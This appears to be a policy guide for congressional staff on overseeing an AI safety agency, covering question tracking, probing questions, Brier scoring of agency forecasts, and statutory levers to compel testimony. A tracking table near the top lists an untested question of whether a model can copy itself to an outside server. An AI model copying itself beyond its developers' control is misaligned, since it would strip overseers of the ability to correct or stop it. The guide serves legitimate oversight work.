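|---|---|---|---|
| Has Developer A's filter failed again since June? | The agency has not asked | Head of testing | 10 days |
| Did any other office ask the agency to remove a finding? | The answer needs legal review | General counsel | 30 days |
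| Can the model copy itself to an outside server? | Nobody has tested it | Head of testing | Test plan in 30 days, result in 90 |

The agency's public report can state how many questions members asked, how many it answered on time and how many are overdue, even if the subjects of those questions are secret.

### Questions that show where knowledge was lost

Members rarely have time for more than a few questions each. The questions below suit any technical risk, and each addresses a different way a committee can end up uninformed.

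| What may have gone wrong | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| The agency never learned the fact | "If this had happened last month, how would you have found out?" |
| The agency knew but did not tell the committee | "What did you leave out because our requirement did not ask for it?" |
| The facts did not reach the right members | "Which committee needs this and has not heard it, and what may I tell its chair?" |
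| Members heard the facts but misunderstood them | "I plan to tell colleagues the following. Which part is wrong?" |

An official who answers the opening question with "the developer would tell us" shows that the agency has no detection method of its own. The question about omissions works best when the chair asks each briefer by name, since one official may not know what another removed. Members may find the last question uncomfortable because it exposes their mistakes to colleagues. It can be easier if staff answer first.

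### Scoring the agency's forecasts

The Brier score measures how close a set of forecasts came to what happened. For each forecast, a staffer takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. The score is the average of the squares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Someone who answered "50 per cent" to everything would score 0.25.

The five forecasts here are invented:

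| Forecast for the past six months | Stated chance | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer will report a serious incident | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| A free model will match last year's best closed model at intrusion | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| A public model will pass every task in the agency's hardest test | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| A developer will delay a release because of a safety test | 40% | No | 0.16 |
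| Criminals will use a model to shut down a water system | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The squares add up to 0.91, which gives a score of 0.18. That is better than the agency would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time. The forecast about the hardest test accounts for 70 per cent of the total error, and it erred on the reassuring side. Members should therefore spend their time on that forecast, for example by asking whether the agency relied on an old rate of progress.

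Five forecasts are too few to rank an agency. Even if every stated probability had been exactly right, these five forecasts would score 0.16 on average, because events with a 20 per cent chance sometimes happen. If no model had passed the hardest test, the same forecasts would have scored 0.06. Staff should keep a running score over several years and treat any single quarter's score as a reason to ask questions.

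An agency also gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. If it believes the chance of an event is *p* but reports *q*, its expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. An agency that believes the chance is 30 per cent but tells the committee 10 per cent worsens its expected score by 0.04 each time.

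An agency can still improve its score by choosing easy questions, such as whether any developer will release a new model this year. The committee should therefore set at least half of the questions, and give each a deadline and a rule for deciding the outcome. Forecasts also need to be numerical, because if an official calls an event "likely" and it happens, the squared gap could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.20, depending on which probability in the official range for "likely" is used.

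If an agency forecasts a break-in and Congress prevents it by paying for better defences, the forecast will score badly even though the warning was useful. The agency can avoid this by giving two probabilities, one if nothing changes and another if the committee acts. Staff can then score only the forecast whose condition was met.

### When answers do not come

When a question is still open after its due date, the committee can use the clerk's record of why it is open to decide what to do next. If nobody has run the test, a subpoena won't produce an answer, and the committee should require the test and pay for it. If the answer is stuck in review, a call from the chair to the reviewing office may be enough. The committee should compel an answer only when officials have it and refuse to give it.

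Congress can then require testimony by statute. A public hearing lets members judge how well a senior official knows the subject, and puts the refusal on record. The provision should make clear that the appearance counts as formal testimony. Wilhelm found that two existing provisions let the named official send someone else. Drafters should avoid this if they want to hold that official responsible.

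Most of these provisions have no penalty, but one comes close. It bars the Treasury secretary from supporting certain actions by the International Monetary Fund unless the secretary has certified that they meet set conditions and, if invited, has testified about them. Appropriations laws use a similar lever when they require an agency to send a spending plan, say, 30 days before it commits the money. For AI, Congress should attach the condition to something that the director wants but public safety does not depend on:

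> Each quarterly report shall list every question from an earlier briefing that the agency has not answered, with the date the answer is due. If an answer is more than 30 days late, the Director shall testify about it in person within 15 days after the chair or the senior minority member of a committee asks. The hearing shall be open, except for classified matters. Until the Director has testified, the agency may spend no more than 90 per cent of the amount provided for the Director's office.

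The spending limit exempts the testing budget, because cutting it would only reduce what the agency knows. Letting the senior minority member call the hearing matters most when the president's party controls the committee. This power invites political use, so Congress could limit each side to two requests a year.

If the director still refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena and then vote for contempt or sue. Wilhelm finds it unclear whether a statutory duty to testify would strengthen Congress's case in court more than a subpoena already does. Courts are also slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear from him until June 2021. An answer about an AI model would be of little use after two years, so a committee should start with faster measures, such as publishing the number of overdue answers or adding a condition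 to the next spending bill.

Asking the developer directly may be quicker, but the White House may be involved in that reply too. Defense Daily reports that President Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their work, and to cooperate with the White House on those requests. A developer that sells to the government could be covered. The committee should therefore ask whether anyone in the executive branch reviewed the developer's reply and, if so, what changed.
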